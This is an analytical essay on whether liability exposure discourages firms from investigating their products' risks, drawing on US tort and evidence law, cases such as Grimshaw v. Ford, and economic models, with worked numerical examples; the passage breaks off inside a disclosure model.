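# Does Liability Exposure Deter Firms from Investigating the Risks of Their Own Products?

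## State the claim so that it can be tested

A company's liability exposure is the money it can expect to lose in damages, penalties and legal costs if its product injures people. The company usually knows more about the product than any outsider, and may employ people to study what can go wrong with it. Some lawyers, executives and scholars argue that fear of lawsuits leads companies to study dangers less, because the research creates documents that an injured customer can later use in court. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, a reduction in useful conduct that comes from fear of legal consequences. Others argue that liability leads companies to study dangers more, because a company that must pay for injuries has good reason to find a danger before its customers do.

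Both arguments turn on what happens to a piece of company research once somebody sues.

### From the laptop to the jury

Suppose a company makes electric scooters. One of its researchers puts 300 brake cables through a simulated year of rain, and nine of them snap. She reports this in a memo to her manager and notes that a stainless cable would cost $3 more. The manager forwards the memo to a vice-president, who puts off switching cables until next year's model. Eight months later a cable snaps on a hill, and the rider breaks her back and sues.

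The rider's lawyer, who has never heard of the memo, gets it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The federal rule, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, lets a party obtain any relevant material that is not privileged, even if it would not be admissible at trial, as long as the request is in proportion to the case. Privilege mainly protects confidential exchanges with lawyers about legal advice, so it does not cover an engineer's memo to her manager. The company has to produce the memo, along with the test data, the drafts and the vice-president's reply.

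The lawyer's first use for the memo is to prove notice, meaning that the company was aware of the risk. Actual knowledge is what a firm really knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a firm as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. Either can be enough. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, extends a seller's duty to warn to dangers it should have known of through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight", a passage that Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, quotes. Had the researcher never run her test, the rider's lawyer would have needed an expert to say that any competent scooter maker would have run one. With the memo in hand he can skip that argument. (When a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers credited evidence of what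 the companies knew, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).)

The next kind of liability is negligence, which is failing to take reasonable care against a risk the firm knew of or should have known of. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reproduces California's standard jury instruction, under which jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. If jurors see the memo, they can base that decision on its failure rate, its $3 remedy and its date.

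The rider may also sue under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. In theory the memo then matters much less, because the rider has to prove that the cable was defective but not what the vice-president knew. In practice, the firm's knowledge can still affect the outcome. Some courts, as Wagner describes, excuse a manufacturer whose research was as good as the science of the day allowed, and jurors can add punitive damages under either kind of liability.

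Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant's conduct. Ramakrishnan notes that the modern standard includes conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. The memo can hurt the company most here, because it is hard to prove that someone consciously disregarded a risk without proving that they knew about it.

The scooter memo resembles a famous real case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 1981. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, was hit from behind by another car, and caught fire. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was terribly burned. Ford had crash-tested the Pinto during development, and the fuel tank had punctured at 21 miles per hour. Engineers had sent the results up the chain of command to the executives who approved production. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made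 the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Grimshaw's case had gone to the jury on both negligence and strict liability, and the appeal judges saw no obstacle to punitive damages in a strict liability case.

The judges in Grimshaw upheld the punitive award because Ford's management knew the crash test results and went ahead with the design anyway, not because Ford had run the tests. Engineers in the industry were expected to redesign and retest after a failure. If Ford had done so, it would still have had the same crash tests in its files, but it would also have fixed the design.

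The Pinto and the scooter are also simpler cases than many products because everyone can see what caused the injury. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs scientific research connecting the two, and the manufacturer may be the only party able to do it. An internal study can then determine whether the victim has a case at all. Wagner's argument is about these latent harms, and she says it may not hold for injuries that appear immediately. A claim about "liability and research" that doesn't specify the type of hazard leaves out this large difference.

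Now suppose that after the crash the scooter company fits stainless cables and commissions a review of what went wrong. Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the rider's lawyer cannot use the new cables to prove fault. The committee that drafted the rule said its main reason was to encourage safety measures, or at least not discourage them. The rule generally does not cover the review, because courts generally do not count post-accident studies as remedial measures, according to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of an evidence treatise. So American evidence law already addresses the worry that lawsuits deter repairs, but its protection mostly does not extend to the investigation that would tell a firm what to repair.

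### Two readings of the same memo

On the chilling view, the scooter company is better off not running the test. Wagner argues that a manufacturer that does no research on long-term hazards can generally avoid liability, while one that does the research may give a plaintiff the proof they lacked. Ramakrishnan makes a newer version of the argument about AI developers, though he thinks the problem is general. He grants that a diligent company can cite its diligence, but argues that the same record helps a plaintiff prove causation and shows that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. He thinks replacing negligence with strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best, because those dangers would remain.

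The opposing view is that liability encourages testing, because a company that pays for every broken back can save money by running a rain test that prevents some of them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the case that liability creates a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing, much as it has in computer security. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that AI developers who document how they manage risk can both improve safety and cut their costs, since US courts judge negligence against reasonable practice. Defendants do cite their research in their defense. In its answer to the lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI pleaded that it had tested its model GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including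 for effects on users' mental health.

Both mechanisms can work at once, even inside one firm. The dispute is about which is stronger, and the answer could well be different for a brake cable than for a slow-acting carcinogen.

### Four claims under one name

Ramakrishnan separates a company's reasons not to test its products from its reasons not to weigh, disclose or follow up on what it has found. "Liability chills research" can therefore mean that liability discourages any of these four activities, and each version of the claim needs its own evidence.

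A firm might **study less** by running fewer tests, asking narrower questions or closing the research team. To show this, a researcher has to measure the firm's investigation directly, in studies, staff hours or money.

A firm might **write down less**. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes a General Motors memo that told staff to keep words such as "defect" and "safety" out of their reports. The memo is good evidence about the vocabulary of those reports, but it doesn't show how many tests GM's engineers ran. Viscusi thinks hostile treatment in court also led carmakers to abandon systematic risk analysis, but he concedes that the causal link between fear of litigation and GM's safety culture "is not known".

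A firm might **share less**. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Tennessee that Meta had run a large study of harm to young Instagram users and then limited who could see the results (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, compared internal documents from US lawsuits with what Meta and TikTok report under European law, and found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data. In both examples the companies had collected the data, which is, if anything, evidence that they had not stopped investigating.

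Or the firm might **act less** on what it finds, as Ford did. Testing this requires the dates of the finding and the repair, and the reason for the delay. A former executive testified that Ford delayed to save money on the car.

One of these can lead to another. An engineer who is not allowed to write "defect" may struggle to get a budget for the next test. But a ban on the word does not by itself establish that the firm tests less. A firm can also study a risk more closely because it has found a way to keep the results quiet.

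### What else makes a firm cut research

Even solid evidence that a firm studies its products less would not show that liability is the reason. Ramakrishnan, who believes in the chilling effect, says that market pressure alone creates much of the incentive not to investigate, because findings can damage a firm's reputation or draw public scrutiny. A Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep user research internal because a famous leak had shown him that outsiders would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The time and expense of research can be enough by themselves to deter a firm. Wagner notes that a single government study of whether a chemical causes cancer took roughly six to eight years.

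These explanations predict somewhat different things, which gives an investigator something to check.

| Possible cause of the cut | What one would expect to find with it |
|---|---|
| Leaks and bad press | The cut follows a leak, and the firm restricts access to findings more than it reduces the work |
| Cost | Research with no legal risk, such as market research, shrinks too |
| Weak methods | Scientists had criticised the studies, and the firm replaces them with better ones |
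| Change of strategy | The firm drops the product or the whole department, whatever the findings were |
| Fear of regulators | The cut falls on findings that the firm would have to report or could be fined for |
| Fear of lawsuits | The cut falls on harms that people can sue over, and work under lawyers' privilege survives |

The rows overlap in practice. A leak produces bad headlines and, months later, lawsuits. Regulators can also prompt research. Viscusi notes that Ford carried out its notorious cost-benefit analysis of fuel-tank fires because it expected a new federal safety rule.

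### The comparison that would isolate liability

To separate the effect of liability from other explanations, researchers need a change in the law that didn't also change those other factors. They can compare similar firms under different legal rules, or one firm before and after a legal change, but it is better to do both. Suppose one state passes a law keeping internal scooter-safety studies out of court, and a neighbouring state does not. The average scooter maker goes from 20 studies a year to 26 in the first state, and from 20 to 23 in the second. Comparing the two increases gives an estimate of three extra studies a year due to the law. A before-and-after comparison in the first state alone would give six, but three of those would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because testing got cheaper everywhere.

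Legal variation of this kind exists. Massachusetts courts have extended the rule on later repairs to exclude the results of a defendant's own investigation into an accident, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, while courts elsewhere generally have not. Such differences are hard to use as a test because a company that sells nationwide cannot know where an injured customer will sue, and Wagner points out that plaintiffs typically control the venue. A protective rule in one state may barely change the company's overall exposure, so a finding of no effect would mean little. Legislatures also often combine measures. If a statute both protects internal studies and cuts fines for firms that report their own violations, either part could cause a rise in studies.

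Asking executives whether lawsuits deter research is quick but yields weak evidence, because an executive who wants legal protection has an incentive to say yes and faces no penalty for being wrong. The person who answers also may not be the one who approves the testing budget. Lobbying statements for and against liability are weak evidence for the same reason. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, says in a summary of its own model bill that strict liability gives AI developers a "powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. That prediction may be right, but it comes from people who want the bill to pass.

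The deeper difficulty is that research that never happened can't be counted. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for over eighty percent of chemicals in commerce, and takes the scarcity as confirmation that manufacturers were choosing ignorance. This is weak evidence, because unavailable research may still exist in a company's files, and because research would also be scarce if testing is expensive and customers do not reward it, as she herself argues. Testing the claim would require knowing how many chemicals firms would have tested under a different rule. Wagner wrote in 1997 that apparently nobody had tried to measure the effect of liability rules on testing for latent harms.

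The strongest evidence comes from places where the law changed for some firms but not for comparable ones, and where someone counted studies rather than memos or press releases. An email in which an executive cancels a study because of lawsuits would be strong evidence about that firm, but poor evidence about how often this happens. An argument about incentives supplies only a hypothesis. The claim that liability makes firms investigate more has to meet the same standard, since a company that doubles its testing after a lawsuit has usually also had bad publicity, which could explain the increase.

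## Work out what a firm gains and loses by looking

Economists model a firm that compares the cost of investigating a danger with the cost of not investigating it, and they ask which legal rules make investigating cheaper. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) surveys the theoretical work on product liability and reports that liability usually, though not always, makes firms more careful. But a firm can be very careful about the dangers it knows of and still avoid learning about others.

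### A firm that pays for every injury

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) sets out the model that later writers mostly start from. In it, a firm does not know whether its activity is dangerous. It can pay a fixed sum to find out, for example by running laboratory tests, and it then decides how much to spend on precautions. It has no insurance and cares only about average costs, so losing $1m for certain is no worse to it than a one-in-ten chance of losing $10m. Shavell showed that under strict liability this firm buys information exactly when the information is worth its price to society, because the firm itself pays for the test, the precautions and the injuries.

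Take a company that makes a spray sealant for wooden floors. There is a 10% chance that the spray damages people's lungs. If it does, it will cause $200m of harm over the next few years, unless the company spends $50m on a new formula that removes the danger completely. A $2m test would tell the company for certain. (The price is realistic. Wagner gives $2m to $4m as the cost of testing whether a chemical causes cancer in the mid-1990s.)

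Testing costs the company $7m on average: $2m for the test, plus a one-in-ten chance of spending $50m on the new formula. If it doesn't test, and the law makes it pay for every injury, it faces a one-in-ten chance of paying $200m, or $20m on average. It could also switch formulas without testing, but that costs $50m. So it tests, which saves it an average of $13m compared with doing nothing. It would test even if the chance of danger were only 1.4%.

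The test creates the same kind of damaging document as the scooter memo, but that doesn't deter the company. It would have to pay any victims with or without the document, so the test affects only whether people are harmed.

### When ignorance is an excuse

Now suppose the law makes the company pay only for dangers it actually knew about. If it tests and gets a bad result, it will spend $50m on the new formula to avoid paying $200m. Testing still costs $7m on average. If the company never tests, it owes nothing, however many people the spray injures, so it doesn't test.

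*Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) summarises Shavell's result that a negligence rule fails to give firms the right incentives if it judges their precautions by what they actually knew. In his model, the rule works if it compares a firm's precautions with those the firm would have taken had it gathered as much information as it should have.

Real courts fall between these rules, and a company can't be sure what a court will say it should have known. Let *q* be the probability that a court finds constructive knowledge and makes the untested company pay. The expected cost of not testing is then $20m times *q*, which exceeds $7m when *q* is above 0.35. Even a company that expects to escape liability six times out of ten will therefore run the test.

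The general formula is more informative than the number. Write *h* for the chance of danger, *H* for the harm, *C* for the cost of the fix and *k* for the cost of the test. The company tests when

*q* > *k*/(*hH*) + *C*/*H*

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.10 for the test plus 0.25 for the new formula. Making the test free would only lower the threshold from 0.35 to 0.25. If the new formula cost $150m instead of $50m, the threshold would rise to 0.85. Firms often avoid testing because they don't want to pay for the fix, and cheaper tests would do little to change that.

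A negligence rule can also lead firms to do too much research, a possibility that people who worry about liability chilling research rarely mention. Kaplow and Shavell made this point in a 1992 paper about legal advice. Someone who learns the risk and then takes due care escapes liability, even for the harm that remains. Suppose the new formula prevents only half the harm and the test costs $6m. Testing then costs society $21m on average, counting the remaining injuries, against $20m for not testing, so the test isn't worth running. But if a court would excuse a company that tested and reformulated, and find one that did neither negligent, the company wouldn't pay for the remaining injuries. It would compare $11m with $20m and run the test anyway.

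### When the study proves the plaintiff's case

All of this assumes that injured customers can show what injured them. Wagner objects to Shavell's analysis on this point, saying he mistakenly assumed that plaintiffs have sources of information other than the manufacturer.

Her own argument about slow-acting hazards has no formal model. She assumes that neither the victims nor the government has the money or time to do the research that courts demand, so a manufacturer that does none has what she calls "immunity for ignorance".

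She thinks the defence some courts allow for state-of-the-art research is too unreliable to change the calculation. A jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short, and the plaintiff can then use any bad results against the company.

Suppose the sealant in the example has been on sale for years, and the rule is still strict liability. If the sealant is dangerous, it has already caused $300m of harm, on top of the $200m to come. Lung disease has many causes, so plaintiffs can prove their case only 5% of the time without the company's study, but 60% of the time with it.

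If the company doesn't test, it has a one-in-ten chance of paying 5% of $500m, which averages $2.5m. If it tests, it pays $2m for the test and has a one-in-ten chance of a bad result. A bad result costs it a further $230m, made up of $50m for the new formula and 60% of the $300m of past harm. Including the test, the average cost is $25m. Testing therefore costs the company ten times as much as not testing, under a rule that was supposed to give perfect incentives.

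Past harm alone doesn't change whether the company gains from testing. If plaintiffs could always prove their case, the company would owe for past injuries whether it tested or not, and testing would still save it $13m. Weak proof is enough to deter testing even for a brand new product, because not testing then costs only $1m. Past harm matters because testing raises the plaintiffs' chance of proving their case from 5% to 60%.

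| Situation | Average cost of not testing | Average cost of testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, plaintiffs can always prove causation | $20m | $7m | Yes |
| Liability only for what the company actually knew | $0 | $7m | No |
| Courts find constructive knowledge half the time | $10m | $7m | Yes |
| Strict liability, proof 5% without the study and 60% with it | $1m | $7m | No |
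| The same, plus $300m of past harm | $2.5m | $25m | No |
| Strict liability, certain proof, plus $300m of past harm | $50m | $37m | Yes |

*How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar 2005) offers the closest formal model to the case with past harm, though in it a recall, rather than a study, triggers the lawsuits. A manufacturer gets a private hint that its product is harmful. It can pay for research to find out for certain, and it can recall the product. If it leaves the product on sale, only some victims win compensation. If it recalls the product, the public takes this as an admission that the product is harmful, and everyone who suffered that type of harm sues and wins. Ben-Shahar concludes that the manufacturer recalls too rarely. It also does too little research, because the results are less useful if it would be reluctant to act on them. The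 problem grows with the number of past customers.

His example of the flood of lawsuits is Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol. Nobody had sued before the 2001 recall, although the label already carried a warning about the risk. Within a year of the recall, there were close to 15,000 suits. He also disagrees with a New Jersey court that speculated that liability for harms discovered later would make manufacturers "invest more actively in safety research". In his model, heavier liability after a recall discourages such research.

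In the sealant example, keeping the study out of court removes most of the cost of testing but still gives the company no financial reason to test. Plaintiffs would again prove 5% of their cases, so a company that found the danger would save only $10m in future damages by spending $50m on the new formula. It would do better to leave the old one on sale. On average, testing and doing nothing would cost $4.5m and testing and reformulating would cost $8.5m, while not testing would still cost $2.5m.

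Wagner's data offer a rough check on which model fits chemicals. The National Research Council found in 1984 that manufacturers had tested chemicals produced at more than a million pounds a year no more often than the rest. If liability were driving research, one would expect more testing of these high-volume chemicals, since they could hurt more people and lead to more lawsuits. Regulation seems to have mattered far more. At least a partial health assessment was possible for 94% of pesticide ingredients and 92% of drug ingredients, which generally need testing before sale, but for only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. These figures suggest that liability gave chemical makers little reason to test, but they don't suggest that it discouraged testing.

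### Punitive damages

In this calculation, punitive damages discourage testing less than one would expect, given that juries award them for ignoring a known danger. A test is worth buying only if the company would act on a bad result, and a company that acts promptly hasn't ignored the danger. If juries punish only firms that find a danger and keep selling, as Ford did, then punitive damages give the sealant company more reason to reformulate after a bad result but don't change its decision about whether to test.

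That depends on juries reaching the right verdict. It may take a year to bring in the new formula, and a jury may punish the company for the injuries of that year. In the simple case at the start, testing has a $13m advantage and a one-in-ten chance of a bad result, so the company would give up testing only if it expected to pay more than $130m in undeserved punitive damages each time it found a danger and fixed it. The Pinto jury awarded less than that, and the judge then cut the award to a small fraction.

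In the case with past harm, testing already leaves the firm worse off, and punitive damages would add to the loss. If half the successful plaintiffs also won punitive damages equal to their compensation, the average cost of testing would rise from $25m to $34m.

Courts could also aim punitive damages at deliberate ignorance. To get the sealant company to test, they would have to make a company that hadn't tested pay more than ten times the ordinary damages, which would raise the cost of not testing from $2.5m to above $25m. Ben-Shahar considers a similar multiplier for manufacturers that fail to recall a product. If only one victim in twenty can prove the case, the manufacturer would pay that victim twenty times the damages. In practice, he says, courts would need to know how many victims go uncompensated, and they would have to pick out the manufacturers that had private information about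 the danger, which he says courts can't verify.

### Firms that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives this as one of two reasons why liability alone does not reduce risk enough; the other is that victims may never sue. In the simple sealant case, a company that can lose at most $60m in court faces an average cost of $6m if it doesn't test, which is less than the $7m cost of testing. A company that can lose less than $70m therefore prefers not to test, even though proof is certain and liability is strict.

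Past harm makes this worse for a reason unrelated to documents. Suppose a sealant company worth $100m finds the danger. Past victims' claims alone could bankrupt it whether or not it switches to the new formula, so it has no financial reason to protect future customers.

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study what a regulator can do when it can't make a firm pay in full for the damage its product causes. The firm in their model gathers evidence gradually, whereas the firm in Shavell's model buys a single answer. They model the evidence as a random path that drifts downwards if the product is safe and upwards if it is dangerous, with enough noise to mislead the firm for a while. Every day of research costs money. The firm launches the product when the path falls below one threshold and abandons it when the path rises above another. If the product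 then causes damage, the regulator sees how strong the evidence of safety was on launch day and sets a penalty, up to a cap that is lower than the damage. If there is no damage, the regulator can't punish the firm.

With no penalty, the firm launches immediately. With the maximum penalty, it may do some research, but it always launches on weaker evidence than society would want. This result assumes that the penalty is smaller relative to the firm's profit than the damage is relative to society's benefit. Poggi and Strulovici then show that the regulator can get more research by setting a lower penalty when the firm has stronger evidence. The penalty may even be negative, so that a very careful firm receives a payment when its product does harm.

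Lower penalties can produce more research, as a small change to the sealant example shows. Say the company can lose at most $70m, and the test misses one danger in five. Not testing costs the company $7m on average. Testing costs $7.4m: $2m for the test, $4m for the average cost of the new formula, and $1.4m in expected penalties for dangers the test misses. The company therefore doesn't test. If the court waives the penalty for a company that tested properly but missed the danger, testing costs $6m and the company tests. The average total cost to society, including injuries, then falls from $20m to $10m.

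This is a good argument for giving firms credit for diligence, but it doesn't answer Wagner's. Poggi and Strulovici assume that everyone can see when the product has caused damage, so the firm's research can't supply missing proof that the product caused harm.

Insurance can also weaken a firm's incentive to investigate. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) extends Shavell's model to risk-averse people and firms that can buy full cover at a fair price. An uninformed firm pays a premium based on the average danger. If it investigates, it will end up paying more or less depending on what it finds, and it may prefer to avoid that risk even when the information is free. This effect can arise under both strict liability and negligence, but it depends on the insurance policy. Under strict liability, an insurer can remove it by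 charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to firms that discover a serious danger and pay for the extra care. I expect the effect to matter less for a large listed company, whose shareholders spread their risks, than for a small firm or an individual doctor.

How much a firm tests also depends on who inside it makes the decision. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by Eads and Reuter, who found design work so divided between departments that executives could wrongly assume somebody else had tested for safety. Managers may also have changed jobs by the time a slow hazard appears. A manager who approves the sealant test spends $2m from this year's budget, but the $20m she saves may appear in someone else's. These problems reduce testing under every rule in the table, and would reduce it even more if nobody could sue.

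### Leaks, rivals and good news

In the cases so far, plaintiffs had only the company's study to rely on, but outsiders might also discover the danger. Suppose, in the case with past harm, that a university laboratory might publish an equally good study after the damage is done. The company would start testing only if it thought this was more than about 80% likely. A small chance of outside discovery does little to encourage testing, which may be why the theory's predictions are bleaker for obscure chemicals than for products that thousands of scientists are already studying.

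If the law protects the company's own study but there is an even chance that somebody leaks it, testing and reformulating costs almost $17m, compared with $8.5m if the study were sure to stay secret. The risk of a leak discourages the test. But once the company has the result, the same risk encourages it to fix the product, because future victims may obtain the proof. If the chance of a leak is above about 36%, the new formula is worth its price. So a whistleblower law could lead firms to act better on their research but do less of it.

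The test will also probably have a clean result, since there is a 90% chance that the sealant is safe. The calculations above give a clean result no value, because the company was going to sell the sealant anyway. In the case with past harm, testing would break even if a clean result were worth $25m to the company. It might be worth that much if people with unrelated lung disease were already suing. It probably wouldn't add that much in sales, if Wagner is right that customers assume products are safe whether or not anyone has tested them.

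Good news from a test becomes valuable once the risk is high enough that the company would switch formulas without testing. Under strict liability with certain proof, if the chance of danger rises to 40%, doing nothing costs $80m on average, so an untested company would pay $50m for the new formula. Testing first costs $22m on average. The whole saving comes from the 60% chance of learning that the old formula is safe. Similarly, in Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer that would otherwise recall its product has the right incentive to check first, even where proof is weak.

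Real tests are less conclusive than this one. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a study which claimed that more than half of the drugs approved in the US later turned out to have serious side effects that the trials had missed. They argue that society learns about some risks only when people use a product. In their model, negligence can therefore do better than strict liability, which may stop firms from releasing the product. A company that expects an ambiguous answer has less to gain from the test, but will still have a written record of the result.

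### Where theory expects silence and where it expects research

Theory predicts that liability will discourage firms from researching their products' risks when plaintiffs would probably lose without that research and probably win with it. This is most likely for diseases that develop slowly and have many causes, for products with a long sales history, and where no outsider is likely to do the research. Theory also predicts that liability will discourage research on any product, even one whose injuries are obvious, if the law excuses firms for risks they didn't know about. In both cases, the effect is stronger when fixing the product is expensive.

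Weighing these gains and losses predicts more research when the injury itself points to the product, as a snapped brake cable does, and the firm can afford to pay damages. The law must also either impose strict liability or hold firms liable often enough for risks they should have known about. Research is more likely for a new product than an old one, because a new product has no past customers whom a bad result could alert.

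These two situations differ in how suspicion affects testing, which an investigator could check from a firm's files. Poggi and Strulovici prove that in their model the firms that are most worried at the start do the most research before launching. The simple sealant case works the same way, at least until the company is so worried that it would change the formula without a test. In the case with past harm, more suspicion makes the company less willing to test, because each additional ten percentage points of suspicion adds $20.5m to the amount it loses by looking.

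## Check what the law does to a firm that stays ignorant or must report

The sealant company gained from ignorance whenever a court would excuse it for a danger it hadn't known about. Most American courts probably wouldn't excuse it, because they follow the latest Restatement on product liability. *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) quotes the Restatement's key sentence: "A seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal."

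If judges and juries could apply that rule perfectly, a firm that skipped a reasonable test would save only the cost of the test. Suppose the scooter company had never tested its brake cables in the rain. A court would treat it as if it had seen nine of them snap, and would ask why it kept selling them. Since the company would have to answer for the result either way, it might as well run the test early enough to change the cable.

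### Reconstructing a test that never happened

In practice the rider's lawyer has to show that a careful company would have run this test before the sale, that the cables would have failed it, and that the company would then have changed them or warned her. This isn't hard for a brake cable, because an expert can buy 300 cables and repeat the test before the trial. A plaintiff with a lung disease that takes twenty years to appear would have to pay for the toxicology herself and prove that the product, not something else, made her ill. Dana cites the law professor Mark Geistfeld, who calls proof of what a reasonable research programme would reveal "extraordinarily demanding". Geistfeld thinks the rule "effectively immunizes" manufacturers from liability even for many risks they could have discovered.

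A few courts have not required plaintiffs to prove that a manufacturer could have foreseen the harm when it sold the product. New Jersey's highest court apparently accepted this rule, known as hindsight liability, in a 1982 asbestos case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*. Under the rule, a company can't gain from ignorance of the risk, but the plaintiff still has to prove what made her ill. Dana points out that this is easier for asbestos victims because asbestosis can be traced to asbestos. He sees no reason to expect that other new materials will cause such recognisable illnesses.

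Plaintiffs do sometimes win by proving what a test would have shown if the firm had run it. Drug companies sold DES to prevent miscarriages without first testing it on pregnant mice. In *Bichler v. Eli Lilly*, decided in New York in 1982, the jury found that they should have run those tests, which would have shown that DES could cause cancer. By the time of the trial, scientists had already linked DES to cancer, which gave the jury an advantage that most juries lack. The case appears in Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004), a follow-up to her earlier article on toxic products.

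In other cases, the evidence came only when a public body did the research. In 1980 the US Center for Disease Control linked toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal illness, to tampons. It asked the manufacturers for their safety research and received almost nothing. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 complaints of the more serious kind since 1975 but had never studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infections. The government's second study identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks.

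Wagner concludes that for these manufacturers and several others ignorance was a "willful, strategic choice". Her cases are good evidence that the companies failed to test, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits was the reason. Scientists at A. H. Robins complained in internal memos that the company had too little data on the long-term safety of its contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, but a wish to save time or money could also explain that gap. Her examples also come from companies whose products eventually drew lawsuits or official scrutiny, so they can't show how often companies benefit from staying ignorant.

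Not testing didn't protect Robins in the end. A decision not to test leaves documents of its own, and a California appeal court saw "substantial evidence of a conscious decision" by Robins not to test the device. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1985. Ignorance can hurt a company even when its product is safe. Merrell Dow had done little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, which contributed to its early defeats in court over birth defects. Later research indicated that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all.

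### How little testing the law demands

Plaintiffs usually can't strengthen their case by pointing to a test that the law required and the company skipped. Wagner reviewed US environmental law and found that makers of pesticides, some new chemicals and a small set of existing products must run prescribed toxicity tests. Factories that release pollution above a threshold need a permit and must report what they release. Most other companies don't have to study the effects of what they make or emit, which leaves that research to regulators and victims.

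A company that accidentally releases a hazardous substance has to notify the authorities if it believes that the amount exceeded a daily limit. Because this duty depends on what the company believes, one that measures its leaks carefully will have to report more often than one that doesn't.

Wagner also explains why a company might not test even to defend itself. Laboratories design screening tests to err on the side of false alarms, and a clean result may show only that rats that swallowed the chemical didn't get cancer. An unfavorable result can therefore do a company great harm, while a favorable one offers limited protection, and competitors who sell the same chemical can use it for free. This imbalance is much smaller for crash tests, where passing is fairly convincing evidence that the fuel tank is sound.

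### Less liability for firms that test

Dana, a law professor at Northwestern University, worked out what a manufacturer would do about a product already on sale. His example is a wrinkle cream with nanoparticles, engineered particles so small that they might pass through the skin and lodge in organs. If the company starts a safety study now and finds harm, it withdraws the cream and compensates the customers injured so far. If it does no study, it keeps selling the cream until a newer product replaces it, and pays only if outside scientists later trace injuries to the cream.

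Write *L*₂ for what the company would owe if it withdrew the cream after a bad result, and *L*₃ for what it would owe if outsiders discovered the harm after the cream's full run. *P* is the chance that they do, *R* is the cost of the study, and *p* is the chance that the study finds harm. Dana's condition for running the study then simplifies to

*P* × *L*₃ > *L*₂ + *R*/*p*

Dana shows how liability alone can deter research, using an example in which a study is almost free and almost certain to detect harm. The company would owe $3m for injuries so far and $400m for injuries over the product's whole run. But there is only a 0.7% chance that outsiders will ever link the injuries to the product, so the company expects to pay $2.8m if it doesn't run the study. Staying ignorant saves it $200,000, while its customers suffer at least another $397m of harm.

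A small change in the example would reverse the company's decision. If the chance of outside discovery were 1%, ignorance would cost $4m and the company would run the study. The formula also implies that a company runs a free, reliable study only if the chance of outside discovery is greater than the share of the total harm already done when the result comes in. That threshold is 0.75% for Dana's cream, but it rises to 50% for a cream that has already done half its damage.

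Stricter courts wouldn't change that comparison. If judges became twice as likely to find that the company should have known, it would expect to owe twice as much after a bad study, and also twice as much if outsiders found the harm. A demanding standard of constructive knowledge can therefore lead a company to pay for a test, but not if the company would rather not have the answer because nobody else is likely to find it.

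Dana would instead reduce the liability of firms that do the research. Under his proposal, Congress would protect nanotechnology firms that test before and after launch from claims that they should have tested more. Customers could still sue a firm that learned of a danger and said nothing. Regulators would supervise the testing, and the public could see the key results. All the firms would have to carry liability insurance, subsidized for those that test, so that injured customers would have some source of compensation.

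Dana insists on both rounds of testing because offering protection for the second alone could backfire. A company that would have tested the cream before launch might instead sell it first and then study the customers. Requiring both rounds makes the protection more expensive to obtain, and Dana accepts that some firms would then continue to do nothing. He also worries that rivals selling the same cream would each prefer the other to pay for the study, since a bad result would probably force both products off the market. He therefore suggests extra benefits for firms that join early.

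Dana proposes this as an experiment and has no data on how many firms would accept the bargain. It would require regulators who can tell a serious study from a token one, in a field where he says companies know more than regulators do.

### A duty to tell can discourage looking

Governments can also leave liability rules unchanged and order firms to disclose what they find. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that such an order can leave firms with less to disclose. In their model, a firm with no competitors can pay to learn how harmful its product is. Customers can't see whether it has done so, but they draw reasonable inferences if it stays silent. The model initially assumes that nobody can sue.

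Suppose many firms each sell a different paint, and each paint is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. A firm's profit in millions of dollars is (20 − *h*)²/4, where *h* is the harm that customers expect. The actual harm is 0 for a harmless paint and 8 for a harmful one. A firm earns $100m if customers know its paint is harmless, $36m if they know it is harmful, and $64m if they think the two are equally likely.

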